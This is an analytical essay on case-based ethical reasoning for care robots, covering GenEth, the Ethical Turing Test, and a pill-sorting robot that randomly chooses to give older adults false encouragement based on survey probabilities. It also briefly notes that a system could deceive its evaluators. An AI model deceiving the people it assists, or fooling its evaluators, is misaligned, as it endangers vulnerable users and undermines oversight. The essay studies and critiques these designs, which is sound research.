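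Anderson and Anderson describe an imagined care-home robot, ETHEL, to show what they hope for. When residents give ETHEL errands, it assigns each one a profile of duty scores and sorts its actions again. If a resident in distress asks for a nurse, ignoring the request would allow harm, so ETHEL puts fetching the nurse ahead of its rounds. Anderson and Anderson suggest that a robot could compute such scores from information entered in advance, sense them or ask a user for them, but in the story they assume that ETHEL can produce the profile.

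Suppose the Nao also had to carry messages between residents, one of ETHEL's errands. The tree currently scores six actions on seven duties in each situation, which makes 42 scores, and a seventh action would raise that to 49. The robot would also need a perception for "a resident has asked me to take a message". This would double the possible combinations of perceptions to 2,048, and the ethicist would have to supply examples that cover the new combinations.

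If the existing duties capture everything at stake, the principle needs no change, because it compares duty scores rather than particular actions. This is an advantage over storing a verdict for each action. But messages can be private, and adding a duty to protect privacy would bring the number of scores per situation to 56 and require a score on that duty for every old action. The new duty would also have no effect on the robot's choices until an ethicist entered a case in which privacy determined the right action, because nothing before then would make GenEth raise the duty's bound.

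### The Ethical Turing Test

To check what GenEth had learned, Anderson and Anderson gave the program and ethicists the same dilemmas. The program passes if enough of its answers match the ethicists' answers. The Andersons call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its performance, which avoids having to define intelligence. Their test likewise avoids having to define "ethical".

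Five ethicists, including the project's own, answered 28 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from four domains: medication reminding, search and rescue, assisted driving, and whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. Each domain had its own learned principle. About 60% of the questions were training cases. For example, the eight driving questions were the six training cases plus two others, one about a driver mildly speeding and one about a driver starting to brake for a bale of hay.

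The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. The project's ethicist agreed every time. Two of the others disagreed on three questions each, another on four and the last on seven. Refused treatment was the most contested domain, and Anderson and Anderson describe the consensus in the other three domains as particularly clear. They add that people are least likely to use an autonomous system for refused treatment because it is so ethically sensitive.

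They also report that a majority sided with the program on all 28 questions, and they take this as a consensus, but on six questions that majority depended on the project's own ethicist. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any one, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five had one. The project's ethicist never disagreed with the program, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six questions. Without the project's ethicist, agreement drops to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

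That is still a good result for principles learned from so few cases, but 60% of the questions were training cases. On those, the program necessarily repeats the verdict it learned, so an outsider who disagrees is disagreeing with whoever supplied the verdict. Only the other 40% test whether the principles extend correctly to new situations.

The test also leaves out the step of turning a situation into duty values. The ethicists read a sentence, but a principle can only work on scores. For the mildly speeding driver, the principle learned from all six driving cases has the car take control if mild speeding counts as one degree on the speed duty, but leaves the driver in control if it counts as zero. Agreement with the ethicists on this question therefore depends as much on the person who chose the score as on the principle.

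Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to emphasize the relevant ethical features more. This might well raise agreement, but partly for the wrong reason, because an ethicist has no chance to notice a feature the program lacks if the question mentions only the features it uses.

Most importantly, the 88% applies only to the questions somebody chose. The driving principle can apply to 18,225 combinations of duty differentials, but there were only eight driving questions, none of which included a pedestrian whom the car could avoid only by leaving its lane. None of the four principles ranked the Nao's six actions.

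A well-chosen question might uncover a gap in the Nao's own principle. One clause accepts any action that is at least 2 better at preventing immobility, provided it is at most 1 worse on commitments and 2 worse on good. The clause sets no limit on harm, and no clause accepts an action that is 2 worse on immobility. If engaging a motionless patient scored 2 better on that duty than reporting a refused life-saving drug, and the two actions scored about the same on commitments and good, the robot would engage the patient first however great the harm. Whether the tree ever produces such scores depends on the ethicist's examples.

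### The case against moral Turing tests

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that such a test is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system's behaviour, because it rests on imitation. A system could deceive its judges, or give acceptable answers based on poor reasoning. Imitating people may also be too low a standard for a machine that can do better. They want designers to use verification instead, building a system whose decisions follow explicit norms through a transparent process, so that people can tell from the process how the system will behave.

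The worry about poor reasoning applies to GenEth, because its four-case driving principle would have scored perfectly on questions like its training cases even though it failed with the pedestrian. Deception is less of a concern, since nobody had to mistake the program for a person and its principle can be inspected. The traceable clauses that Anderson and Anderson value are also part of what Arnold and Scheutz ask for.

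Verification needs a standard to check a program against. Dennis and Fisher describe the successful verification of ETHAN, a program that chooses between plans for an unmanned aircraft. Its developers used model checking, an automated method of proving properties of a program, to show that ETHAN chose a plan that violated an ethical principle only if every other available plan was worse. The proof takes the ranking of violations as given. Dennis and Fisher note that errors can enter both when programmers implement a set of rules and when they try to express people's values as rules. Verification addresses the first kind of error, but addressing the second still requires asking people, for example by comparing a program's answers with those of ethicists.

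The objection therefore shows that an 88% score should not be treated as a certificate, though ethicists' answers can still be used as evidence. The Nao was also less transparent than its traceable clauses suggest. Liao and colleagues, who include the Andersons, write that the existing version could not explain its actions because much of its knowledge was implicit, including what the decision tree had learned. They propose treating each action's scores as an argument for doing it, which the argument for a preferable action can defeat. In the case of the refused medicine, the argument for warning defeats those for notifying, charging and waiting for a task, and no argument defeats it. The robot can then name the clause that decided each comparison.

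### A robot that consults a care practitioner's opinions

A later system stores judgements about individual situations and consults them while it runs. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot that reminds a resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, simply record the incident or remind the resident again.

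This robot is also a case-based reasoner, although the paper's title suggests one built on a moral theory. Each stored case describes a scenario and one possible behaviour, and records whether an expert found that behaviour acceptable and which value the expert had in mind. All the opinions come from one practitioner with over ten years' experience in care facilities. For a new scenario, the robot retrieves the three nearest cases and gives closer ones more weight. The published retrieval rule sets no maximum distance, so the robot always retrieves an opinion, even if the nearest cases are very different from the new scenario.

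The robot combines this opinion with two fixed rules, to obey the resident and to report medicine that the resident acknowledged but did not take. It also has a "character", a group of settings for the weight it gives to autonomy and wellbeing and the risk it accepts. It may break a rule if the retrieved opinion supports doing so and the action suits its character. This design is linked to virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it and holds that people learn to act well by observing good examples.

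Ramanayake and Nallur ran four characters through six versions of the dilemma, combining three levels of medical importance with either no missed doses or two. This gave the robot the information about the medicine that the Nao's perceptions lack. Two ethicists rated all 24 results from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of the 48 ratings, 37 were 4 or 5, ten were 3, and one was 2. The average was about 4.1.

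The robot rated 2 had moderate settings and kept asking the resident to take a low-impact medicine, such as a painkiller, after two missed doses. The practitioner thought the robot should eventually just record the incident, but the robot rejected this because doing so would have reduced the resident's wellbeing by more than the robot's character settings allowed. Both ethicists gave a 4 to the robot that did record the incident. In this one comparison, the practitioner's stored opinion was a better guide than the character settings.

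These ratings do not measure quite the same thing as the Ethical Turing Test. In that test, ethicists chose an action themselves, while these two judged behaviour they were shown, and Ramanayake and Nallur asked them to consider the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. In the version with a medicine of medium importance and two missed doses, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident failed to take the medicine, yet one ethicist rated them 3, 3, 4 and 5. Asked about the two lowest marks, the ethicist said that robots with such a strong preference for autonomy should have been expected to act on it, even against the expert's opinion. A high rating may therefore mean that a robot acted in character rather than that it acted rightly.

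The six versions cover every combination of the values chosen for importance and missed doses, but the simulated resident behaves the same way in all six, postponing and acknowledging for as long as the robot keeps asking. Ramanayake and Nallur say they simplified the dilemma and the surroundings, and that the system is not meant for real use.

The robot's autonomy score for just recording a missed dose is positive, on the assumption that the resident meant to miss it. This simplification matters particularly in a care home, because the robot could not tell whether a resident had skipped the dose on purpose or had acknowledged the reminder and then forgotten. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot may need to find out what people want before it decides whether to intervene. Their example is a home robot that checks whether a smoker knows the risks and, if so, leaves them alone. A medicine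 robot could likewise ask the resident whether they meant to skip the dose, but it would then have to judge whether someone with a failing memory had given a reliable answer.

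## The pill-sorting robot: choosing the most similar surveyed case

The pill-sorting robot that Chen and colleagues designed draws on surveys of 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts, whereas the robot that Ramanayake and Nallur simulated used the opinions of one care practitioner. The pill-sorting robot came out of a joint Georgia Tech and Penn State project that ran from February 2019 to January 2024, according to Penn State's grant summary, *Do the Right Thing*.

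### Following one decision

Chen and colleagues work through an example with a Nao, the same small humanoid that the Andersons used. The robot is consulting the utilitarian set, one of its six sets of cases, when an older adult makes a mistake. Its detection module registers acceptable performance and a calm mood. The case selection module looks for the stored case with the most similar features, for example by measuring the Euclidean distance between them:

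$$d=\sqrt{(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})^2+(m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{old}})^2}$$

Here *p* is performance and *m* is mood, each coded as 0 or 1. If a set has a case for each of the four possible situations, one case is always at distance zero from the current situation. The robot then looks up its answer in a table, and similarity matters only if a case is missing.

The retrieved case holds a probability for each action, which the researchers derived from the survey answers. The robot picks an action at random, weighted by these probabilities, a method called "roulette wheel selection". In the example, it picks deception. The robot also picks a gesture at random, using probabilities the researchers set themselves, and performs "Happy Motion 1" while giving the user false feedback.

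The original plan was for the robot to choose the ethical framework itself. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) proposed that the robot estimate moral emotions such as empathy and use them to decide which framework takes precedence. It would compute its empathy by subtracting its own threshold from the situation's power to arouse empathy and scaling the result. The 2022 design leaves the choice to a person and treats moral emotions as a later extension. In *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*, Surendran, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2022) write that features of the interaction may "one day" determine the framework. This design is easier to test because a tester who knows which set of cases is in use has four situations to try, while a robot that switches between sets could act on any of 24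 cases.

### The surveys behind the cases

The researchers recruited lay respondents in January 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A month later they invited 30 ethics experts and received 22 valid responses. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* defines an expert as a philosophy professor who teaches ethics. Lay respondents gave their own opinions, while the experts worked out what each of five ethical theories would recommend. Each case has answers from at most 22 experts, so if one expert changes an answer, the case's probabilities shift by at least 4.5 percentage points.

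Both groups also judged a second scenario, in which an adult plays a board game with a child and may lose on purpose or let the child cheat. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the learner was performing badly, lay respondents were wary of deception in the riskier pill-sorting task. The experts were too when they applied four of the five theories: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. The fifth was social justice theory. For a struggling user, the choice between lay and expert cases may therefore matter less than one would expect.

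These surveys asked how one person should treat another. Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *From HHI to HRI*, call it "largely an open question" whether such judgements carry over to robots. They also list factors besides mood that could matter: the age of the person deceived, the risk, and whether the deceiver acts or lets someone else break the rules.

*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues, reports three surveys in which the group investigated several of these factors in early 2023. One survey described a human teacher or player, another described a robot, and the last added videos of the robot. The researchers sent each survey to 100 people and kept 86, 82 and 78 responses. They added scenarios about a board game with an older adult and a swimming lesson in which the teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, but does not intend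 to keep the promise. The table gives the share of answers that accepted deception.

| Scenario | Person (text) | Robot (text) | Robot (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming, child | 29% | 18% | 33% (text only) |
| Board game, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Board game, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Melo Cruz and colleagues conclude that age and risk influence whether people accept deception. They are cautious about the effect of risk because their scenarios also differ in other ways. For example, the word "game" appears only in the low-risk scenarios. They could not draw a specific conclusion about the learner's mood or performance, the only two features the pill-sorting robot uses.

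Their published tables do allow a closer look at three of the robot's four situations. They pair each respondent's answer about the older adult with the same respondent's answer about the child, so one can add up the answers on pill sorting alone:

| The older adult is | Person (text) | Robot (text) | Robot (video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated, performing well | 24 of 85 (28%) | 19 of 81 (23%) | 32 of 78 (41%) |
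| Frustrated, performing poorly | 15 of 85 (18%) | 10 of 82 (12%) | 27 of 77 (35%) |
| Calm, performing well | 23 of 85 (27%) | 13 of 82 (16%) | 19 of 78 (24%) |

In all three surveys, fewer people accepted false encouragement of a frustrated learner when the learner was doing badly, which agrees with the 2020 result. Performance may therefore belong among the features. However, the published analysis doesn't test this difference, which is only five to nine people in each survey.

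### What a random verdict means

In every cell of that table, most people reject false encouragement. A robot that followed the majority would therefore always give these users an accurate assessment, but the pill-sorting robot would sometimes lie to them because its wheel can land on the minority's choice. With the odds from the text survey about a robot, it would falsely encourage a frustrated, struggling user after about one mistake in eight. Over ten such mistakes, the chance of at least one lie is 1 − (72/82)¹⁰, or about 73%.

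This seems a poor way to use the answers. A split of 72 to 10 measures how many people approve of a lie, and using it to decide how often a robot should lie requires a further assumption. None of the 72 objectors would be satisfied by a robot that lies only occasionally, and the ten others might find its behaviour erratic. This objection doesn't apply to the gestures, because Chen and colleagues vary them to keep the robot from being repetitive.

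Two remarks in the group's other papers could be used to defend the wheel. Arkin and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the same person may act differently when a situation recurs. That may be true, but the wheel reproduces differences between people, which needn't match how much any one person varies. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* suggests that where people can't agree, a robot could do something that at least some of them would find reasonable. The abstract adds that this is easier to defend when the stakes are low. This argument suits letting a child win at a board game, where the stakes are low and opinion is split almost evenly. It suits pill sorting less well, because that is the group's example of a high-risk task and opinion on it is lopsided.

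The draw also makes the exact percentages matter, whereas a majority rule would depend only on which side is larger. Melo Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge deception by a robot much as they judge deception by a person. Most respondents opposed deception in pill sorting whether the deceiver was a robot or a person. But a draw based on the answers about a person would produce a lie about one time in four, compared with about one in seven for the text answers about a robot. For the frustrated, struggling user, 12% of people who read a description accepted a robot's lie, compared with 35% of those who also saw a video. Different people answered the two surveys, but chance seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, and it's unclear which figure should go into the case.

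Testing also becomes harder. A tester who runs the robot once in each of its four situations reaches 100% test coverage but sees only one of the two possible actions in each. If the robot has a 10 in 82 chance of lying, it takes 24 runs in the same situation to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie, and about 165 to estimate how often the robot lies to within five percentage points. This is hardly a problem in software, where an engineer can read the probabilities directly from the case, but repeating one situation 165 times with live participants would be a major study.

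Random choice can also hide faults elsewhere in the robot. If the detection module mistakes a frustrated user who is performing well for a calm one, the robot will lie 16% of the time instead of 23%. Since both actions are possible in both situations, no single response is evidence of a mistake. By the usual statistical standards, a tester who looked only at the robot's actions would need over 200 runs to notice the fault. Testers can address this by logging the detection module's output and checking it separately, much as Dennis and Fisher recommended for ethical evidence in general.

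### Adding a feature

People hardly ever mentioned mood when explaining their answers about pill sorting. In all three 2023 surveys, Melo Cruz and colleagues counted one explanation that referred to the older adult being calm and none that referred to frustration. Among people who ruled out false encouragement altogether, the most common reason was that mistakes with pills can harm or kill. In the survey about a human teacher, 48% of them gave this reason, as did 61% and 65% in the two surveys about a robot.

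The robot has no feature for how dangerous a mistake is. Suppose a calm user whose performance is otherwise acceptable puts a vitamin in Tuesday's compartment instead of Wednesday's. If the same user puts in a double dose of a heart drug, the robot retrieves the same case and picks its response at random with the same probabilities. It is therefore as likely to praise the dangerous mistake as the harmless one, even when all four cells are full.

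Chen and colleagues write that their architecture "can easily be extended to more descriptive variables", including scalar and categorical ones, "with an updated case base". The software is easy to extend because the distance formula works with any number of features, but updating the case base takes more work. The next table assumes yes-or-no features, 100 lay respondents who judge every situation, and 22 experts who judge every situation under each of the five theories.

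| Features | Situations | Cells in six sets | Judgements per expert | Judgements in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 840 |
| 3 | 8 | 48 | 40 | 1,680 |
| 5 | 32 | 192 | 160 | 6,720 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6,144 | 5,120 | 215,040 |

Adding one more feature is feasible and would be well worth the extra 840 judgements, because it would let the robot distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. Ten features would be too many for this method. The 2023 text surveys had 30 questions about the scenarios and took about a quarter of an hour, so at the same pace each expert would need about 40 hours. The researchers could divide the questions among more people, but they would need many more ethicists.

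They could also leave most cells empty. If the features acted independently, a statistical model could estimate the effect of each from a small sample of situations and predict the rest. But the model would make errors wherever a feature counts for an action in one setting and against it in another, as moral particularists say it can.

Nearest-case retrieval is another way to handle empty cells, and it would make the robot's choice depend on similarity. But Euclidean distance depends on the units. Suppose the designers replace the yes-or-no performance feature with the percentage of pills sorted correctly, and keep mood as 0 for calm and 1 for frustrated. A calm user gets 60% right. One stored case has a calm user with 57%, at a distance of 3. Another has a frustrated user with 61%, at a distance of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. The second is closer, so the robot treats the calm user as a frustrated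 one. If the designers express performance as a fraction between 0 and 1, the distances become 0.03 and about 1, and the robot picks the calm case. The choice of units therefore affects how much weight each feature gets, and the survey answers don't determine which units to use.

*A Robot Ethics Dilemma* instead proposes restricting robots to narrow, strictly defined situations, such as deciding whether to deceive an opponent in a board game. This keeps the number of cells small, but it works better for a board game, where the rules fix most of what can happen, than for pill sorting in someone's home. A restricted robot also needs to recognise when it has left its defined situation, and it cannot tell this from the two features.

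### ChatGPT as a source of judgements

If collecting human judgements is the expensive part, a language model might supply judgements instead. In *Robots, Case-based Reasoning, and ChatGPT*, Arkin, Borenstein and colleagues proposed exploring ChatGPT alongside human respondents as a source for what counts as ethical behaviour. They expected it to reflect the biases of its training data and were concerned that it is less transparent than a case-based system, where one can look up the case behind an action.

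In *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) gave the four robot scenarios to six language models from 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, and compared their answers with those of the 82 people in the text survey about a robot. On pill sorting, every model that answered agreed with the human majority in opposing deception. One model, Cohere's Coral, refused all the questions, and Claude refused those about the child learning to swim. The models differed more from people on the board games, where most models answered that the robot should play fairly, while people were more willing to let it lose on purpose.

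The agreement on pill sorting is weaker evidence than it looks, because the majority opposed deception throughout and a program that always answered "no" would have matched it perfectly. To be useful for extending the case base, a model has to detect when a new feature changes the verdict. Testing this requires questions on which the majority's answer changes.

GPT-4 came closest to the human majority overall. Its only two mismatches concerned whether the robot should play badly after a child made a poor move. GPT-4 answered yes, while 54% of people were against it if the child was calm and 52% if the child was frustrated. A robot that chose at random in those proportions would also play badly on purpose almost half the time, so the mismatches count little against GPT-4. However, Rogers and colleagues put each scenario to each model once, which yields a yes or a no, whereas the pill-sorting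 robot needs the share of people who would say yes.

Asking the same model many times would produce a percentage, but there is little reason to expect that percentage to match the spread of opinion among people. Ohio State's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* summarises a separate study that compared ratings of 60 situations by two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The ratings correlated strongly but differed clearly in 52 situations. One model gave only nine different ratings across all 60 situations and the other gave 16, compared with 57 for people. A model like this might rank situations in a sensible order and still be a bad source of probabilities for a wheel. Later projects use language models to write new cases as well as to judge them, which raises further problems.

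### The planned trials with people

In 2022 Chen and colleagues were still implementing the architecture. They planned to test it on physical robots in both scenarios and find out whether people considered the robots' actions morally acceptable, ideally by having people interact with them. The 2019 plan by Arkin and colleagues went further. They wanted to evaluate each ethical framework separately, compare it with a robot that switched between frameworks, and see whether the robot's decisions improved with experience.

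The project has ended, and searches found no published results from these trials, although some may exist. The group developed robots for its scenarios and filmed scenes with a robot for the 2023 survey, but the published evidence consists of people's opinions about situations they read about or watched on a screen. It includes no live tests of any of the four situations.

Melo Cruz and colleagues explain that such trials are difficult because putting someone in a real ethical dilemma can harm them, and review boards are unlikely to approve it. Researchers in this field therefore usually rely on written descriptions. Still, Shim and Arkin (2016) ran a study of a deceptive robot with elderly participants, to explore when a robot's deception might benefit the person it deceives. Researchers could test the pill-sorting robot with beads instead of pills, to learn whether it recognises frustration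 and how people react to praise they haven't earned. But a mistake with beads hurts nobody, so the trial would leave out the danger that objectors mentioned most.

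## Measuring which problems a case base can solve

A case base with more than a few features will have far more empty cells than full ones, as the counts for the pill-sorting robot show, so its designers need to know which empty cells the stored cases can fill. Researchers in case-based reasoning have had a way to estimate this since the mid-1990s. They wanted the estimate to help decide which cases a program could safely delete when its case base grew too large to search quickly. They call the range of problems that a program can solve its *competence*. Competence is a stricter measure than case coverage because a wrong answer adds to case coverage but not to competence.

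### Coverage sets and reachability sets

Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget*, describe competence with two sets. A case's *coverage set* contains the problems that the case can solve. A problem's *reachability set* contains the cases that can solve it. Nobody can list every problem a program will ever meet, so Smyth and Keane let the stored cases stand in for future problems. Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, write the two sets for a case base *C* as

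$$\text{Coverage}(c)=\{c'\in C:\text{Solves}(c,c')\}$$

$$\text{Reachability}(c)=\{c'\in C:\text{Solves}(c',c)\}$$

where Solves(*c*, *c′*) means that the program can solve the problem in *c′* by using case *c*. The two sets sort cases into four kinds:

| Kind of case | How to recognise it | What deleting it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | No other case solves it | Competence falls at once |
| Spanning | It links regions that other cases cover separately | Nothing, unless those other cases go too |
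| Support | It belongs to a group of cases with identical coverage sets | Nothing, as long as one member of the group remains |
| Auxiliary | Another case solves it and covers everything it covers, and more | Nothing |

Smyth and McKenna also measure how much each case contributes:

$$\text{RelativeCoverage}(c)=\sum_{c'\in \text{Coverage}(c)}\frac{1}{|\text{Reachability}(c')|}$$

If only one case solves a problem, it gets full credit for it. If four cases solve the problem, each gets a quarter.

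### Deleting cases without losing competence

The table leads to a deletion policy called *footprint deletion*, which removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases (starting with the largest group), then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only when no others are left. Its name comes from the *competence footprint*, the smallest case base that can solve every problem the full one can.

Smyth and Keane tested footprint deletion on a program that valued houses by finding the most similar house in its case base. It began with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems. The program then worked through those problems and stored each one as a new case. Once it held 75 cases, it had to delete one before adding another. Footprint deletion kept competence at 100%. Random deletion reduced it to 86%, and a standard policy of deleting the cases that save the least computing time reduced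 it to 80%. The standard policy came from programs that can still work out an answer from scratch after a deletion, only more slowly, but a case-based program that loses a pivotal case may never solve that problem again.

Of the original 50 cases, 20 were pivotal, five were auxiliary and 25 were support cases in seven groups. The program therefore needed only the 20 pivotal cases and one from each group, 27 in total. When Smyth and Keane limited the case base to just over 25 cases, footprint deletion reached about 90% of full competence, compared with about 60% for the other two policies.

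This is a single experiment on house prices, but it is good evidence that the number of cases is a poor measure of what a case base can do. The estimates are reliable only if the stored cases are a representative sample of the problems to come, an assumption Smyth and Keane state openly. *How Many Cases Do You Need?* (Leake and Wilson, 2011) reports the usual defence, which is that if past cases did not resemble future problems, case-based reasoning would be the wrong method anyway.

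That is reasonable for a program whose cases are past house sales. But ethical case bases usually hold invented dilemmas that were easy to settle, and a robot in someone's home will meet a different mixture of problems.

### A worked example with six cases

An invented example shows how misleading the estimate can be. Suppose a robot rates each mistake its user makes from 0 to 4 on two features, the risk of harm and the user's distress, which gives 25 possible situations. Ethicists have judged six of them, written here as (risk, distress). They decided that the robot should falsely encourage the user at (1,3), (1,4) and (2,3), and tell the truth at (1,1), (1,0) and (2,1).

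The robot applies a case to any situation at most one step away, where each point of difference on either feature counts as one step (the *city-block distance*). One stored case solves another if the two are within one step of each other and have the same verdict. In the table, capital letters mark the judged cases (E for encourage, T for tell the truth), and lowercase letters mark situations that take their verdict from a judged case. Question marks show where cases with opposite verdicts are equally close, and dashes show where no case is close enough.

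| | Distress 0 | Distress 1 | Distress 2 | Distress 3 | Distress 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk 4** | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Risk 3** | – | t | – | e | – |
| **Risk 2** | t | T | ? | E | e |
| **Risk 1** | T | T | ? | E | E |
| **Risk 0** | t | t | – | e | e |

*Leave-one-out testing* removes each case in turn and checks whether the remaining cases give the same verdict for it. Here they do for all six cases, but only 14 of the 25 situations get a single verdict. Two get conflicting verdicts and nine get none, including all five at the highest risk.

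The score is perfect because the cases are next to each other. Five judged cases at (0,3), (1,0), (2,2), (3,4) and (4,1) would be too far apart to solve one another, so leave-one-out testing would score them 0 out of 5. Yet together they would cover 21 of the 25 situations and never conflict, whatever their verdicts. For a case base this small, leave-one-out testing mostly measures how tightly the cases cluster.

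Footprint deletion goes wrong in the same way. The case at (1,3) solves both of the other "encourage" cases and covers every stored case they cover, so they are auxiliary. The same is true of (1,1) and the other two "truth" cases. The policy could delete all four auxiliary cases, and under the model the remaining two would still solve all six. On the full grid, though, the number of situations with a single verdict would fall from 14 to eight, and the number out of reach would rise from nine to 16. For example, only the case at (2,3) reaches (3,3), although it looks redundant among the stored cases.

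### Estimating coverage when there are few cases

Leake and Wilson looked for an estimate that would work early on, before the stored cases can be trusted to represent future problems. They define competence as the share of all possible problems *P* for which the program retrieves a case and adapts it into a correct solution:

$$\text{Competence}(C)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\text{Correct}(\text{Adapt}(\text{Retrieve}(C,p),p))$$

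Their *Monte Carlo* method draws random problems from the whole space and counts how many lie close enough to a stored case. It can draw as many problems as computing time allows, whereas leave-one-out testing is limited to one test problem per case. On the invented grid, 16 of the 25 situations, or 64%, are close enough to a case. An estimate from 50 random draws, the number Leake and Wilson used, would usually fall within about 13 percentage points of that. This would be far lower than the 6 out of 6 from leave-one-out testing, although it would still count the two contested situations as covered.

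Leake and Wilson compared the methods on four public data sets, none of them about ethics. The tasks were to recognise internet advertisements, classify particles, predict people's income level and judge whether buyers would find a car acceptable. On the advertisement and particle tasks, both methods took a while to track the program's real accuracy but then followed it closely. On the income and car tasks, leave-one-out testing with all the cases tracked it best and Monte Carlo did worst.

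They also tried to predict how many cases a program would eventually need. Competence tends to rise quickly and then level off, so they fitted the curve $f(x)=c\,(1-(x+b)^{-p})$ to the estimates, where *x* is the number of cases and *c* is the level that competence approaches. The table gives the errors in these predictions once the program had 120 cases, as a percentage of the final size of the case base:

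| Data set | Leave-one-out, 50 tests | Leave-one-out, all cases | Monte Carlo, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | No prediction | 19% | 15% |
| Particles | No prediction | 27% | 2% |
| Income | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| Cars | 1,038% | 15% | 18% |

Monte Carlo beat full leave-one-out testing on three of the four data sets at this point. Over the whole experiment its errors on this task were higher, but it could often make a prediction when leave-one-out testing could not. These mixed results don't justify dropping either method. The case bases were also large for this field, since GenEth learned its driving principle from six cases and 120 judged dilemmas would be unusually many.

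Leake and Wilson describe but did not test two refinements that would suit ethics well: sampling more often from situations the program is likely to meet, and weighting each uncovered problem by how serious it would be to leave it unsolved. On the grid, 36% of situations are uncovered. Weighting situations in proportion to their risk raises the uncovered share to 58%, because the gaps are mostly where a mistake would do the most harm.

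### Searching for the missing cases

Once an estimate has revealed gaps, designers must decide which new cases to ask for. Watson, in *Case-Based Reasoning 6*, a set of lecture slides, calls an uncovered region a "competence hole" and distinguishes holes that need more cases from those that exist only because the combination of features is impossible. He suggests looking between neighbouring groups of cases and building a new case there from the average of their features. Massie, Craw and Wiratunga (2005), in *Complexity-Guided Case Discovery for Case Based Reasoning*, look near the boundaries where the answer changes. Their two algorithms found cases that significantly improved accuracy on five public data sets.

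On the grid, both approaches lead to the contested middle. Averaging the two groups gives a risk of about 1.3 and a distress of 2, and the closest grid point is (1,2). That case is a sensible one to put to ethicists, but neither approach would lead to the row with the highest risk, because that row lies beyond both groups instead of between them. A random sample of the whole grid would easily find that row.

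Programs can also generate cases for unexplored regions. In *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, Schack (2023) adapts existing cases into "ghost cases", adds them to the case base, and then compresses the result to the required size. He tested the method on five data sets after removing a region of cases from each, so that the remaining cases no longer represented the test problems. He compared it with ordinary compression, which can only choose among existing cases. At two-thirds compression, ghost cases raised competence by between 7 and 16 percentage points on four of the data sets, which described houses, irises and wines. On the fifth, a set of car evaluations, they lowered it by 8 points.

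These results are encouraging for house prices, but the ghost cases in that comparison had answers taken from the original data, which matters a great deal for ethics. They were real cases that Schack had held back and used to simulate successful adaptation. In a further test on the house data, a program made the ghost cases with 40 automatically generated rules, and the method still beat ordinary compression. Even so, Schack warns that nothing guarantees a ghost case's solution is correct, and he suggests asking an expert to check it.

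In the invented example, the simplest adaptation would copy a case's verdict to a neighboring position. The "encourage" case at (2,3) would produce a ghost case at (3,3), which would produce another at (4,3). The robot would then have a stored case for lying to a distressed user about the most dangerous kind of mistake, which no ethicist had approved. It would be much safer to leave the verdicts of ghost cases blank and give the cases to ethicists as a list of questions.

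Schack also proposes *predictive case discovery*, which requests cases before the program needs them. The method identifies kinds of problem that have been common recently and requests solutions to variations on them from an outside source. He tested it on simulated journeys through networks of 100 places, where a few destinations were much more popular than the rest. The program grouped past journeys into eight clusters, picked a cluster at random, changed one end of its most central journey and requested a route. While the popular destinations stayed the same, the program had less adaptation to do with these requests than with random ones. When the popular destinations changed abruptly halfway through, the amount of adaptation rose more steeply than with random requests, because the method had been collecting cases for the old pattern.

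A care robot could use the method when residents start taking a new medicine, by asking for verdicts on the refusals and mistakes that are becoming common. It would be less useful for a rare emergency, which may not appear in any cluster until it happens. The simulation also had an advantage over ethics, because a computer can work out a route between any two places.

### What it takes to "solve" an ethical problem

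All of these measures depend on what counts as solving a problem. A house-valuation program solves a problem if its estimate is close enough to a known price. In ethics, the known answers are verdicts people have already given, so the unjudged situations that designers care about don't have any. Monte Carlo estimation avoids this difficulty because it needs only a similarity threshold and doesn't check answers. This makes it practical for an ethical case base, but it measures case coverage, not competence.

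Changing the threshold can also change the result without any new judgement. If the robot on the grid used the nearest case up to two steps away instead of one, the share of situations within reach would rise from 64% to 88%. One of the newly covered situations is (4,3), where the robot would encourage the user falsely. Leake and Wilson leave the choice of threshold to future work. An ethicist would have to help choose it, because widening the threshold amounts to claiming that the extra differences don't matter morally.

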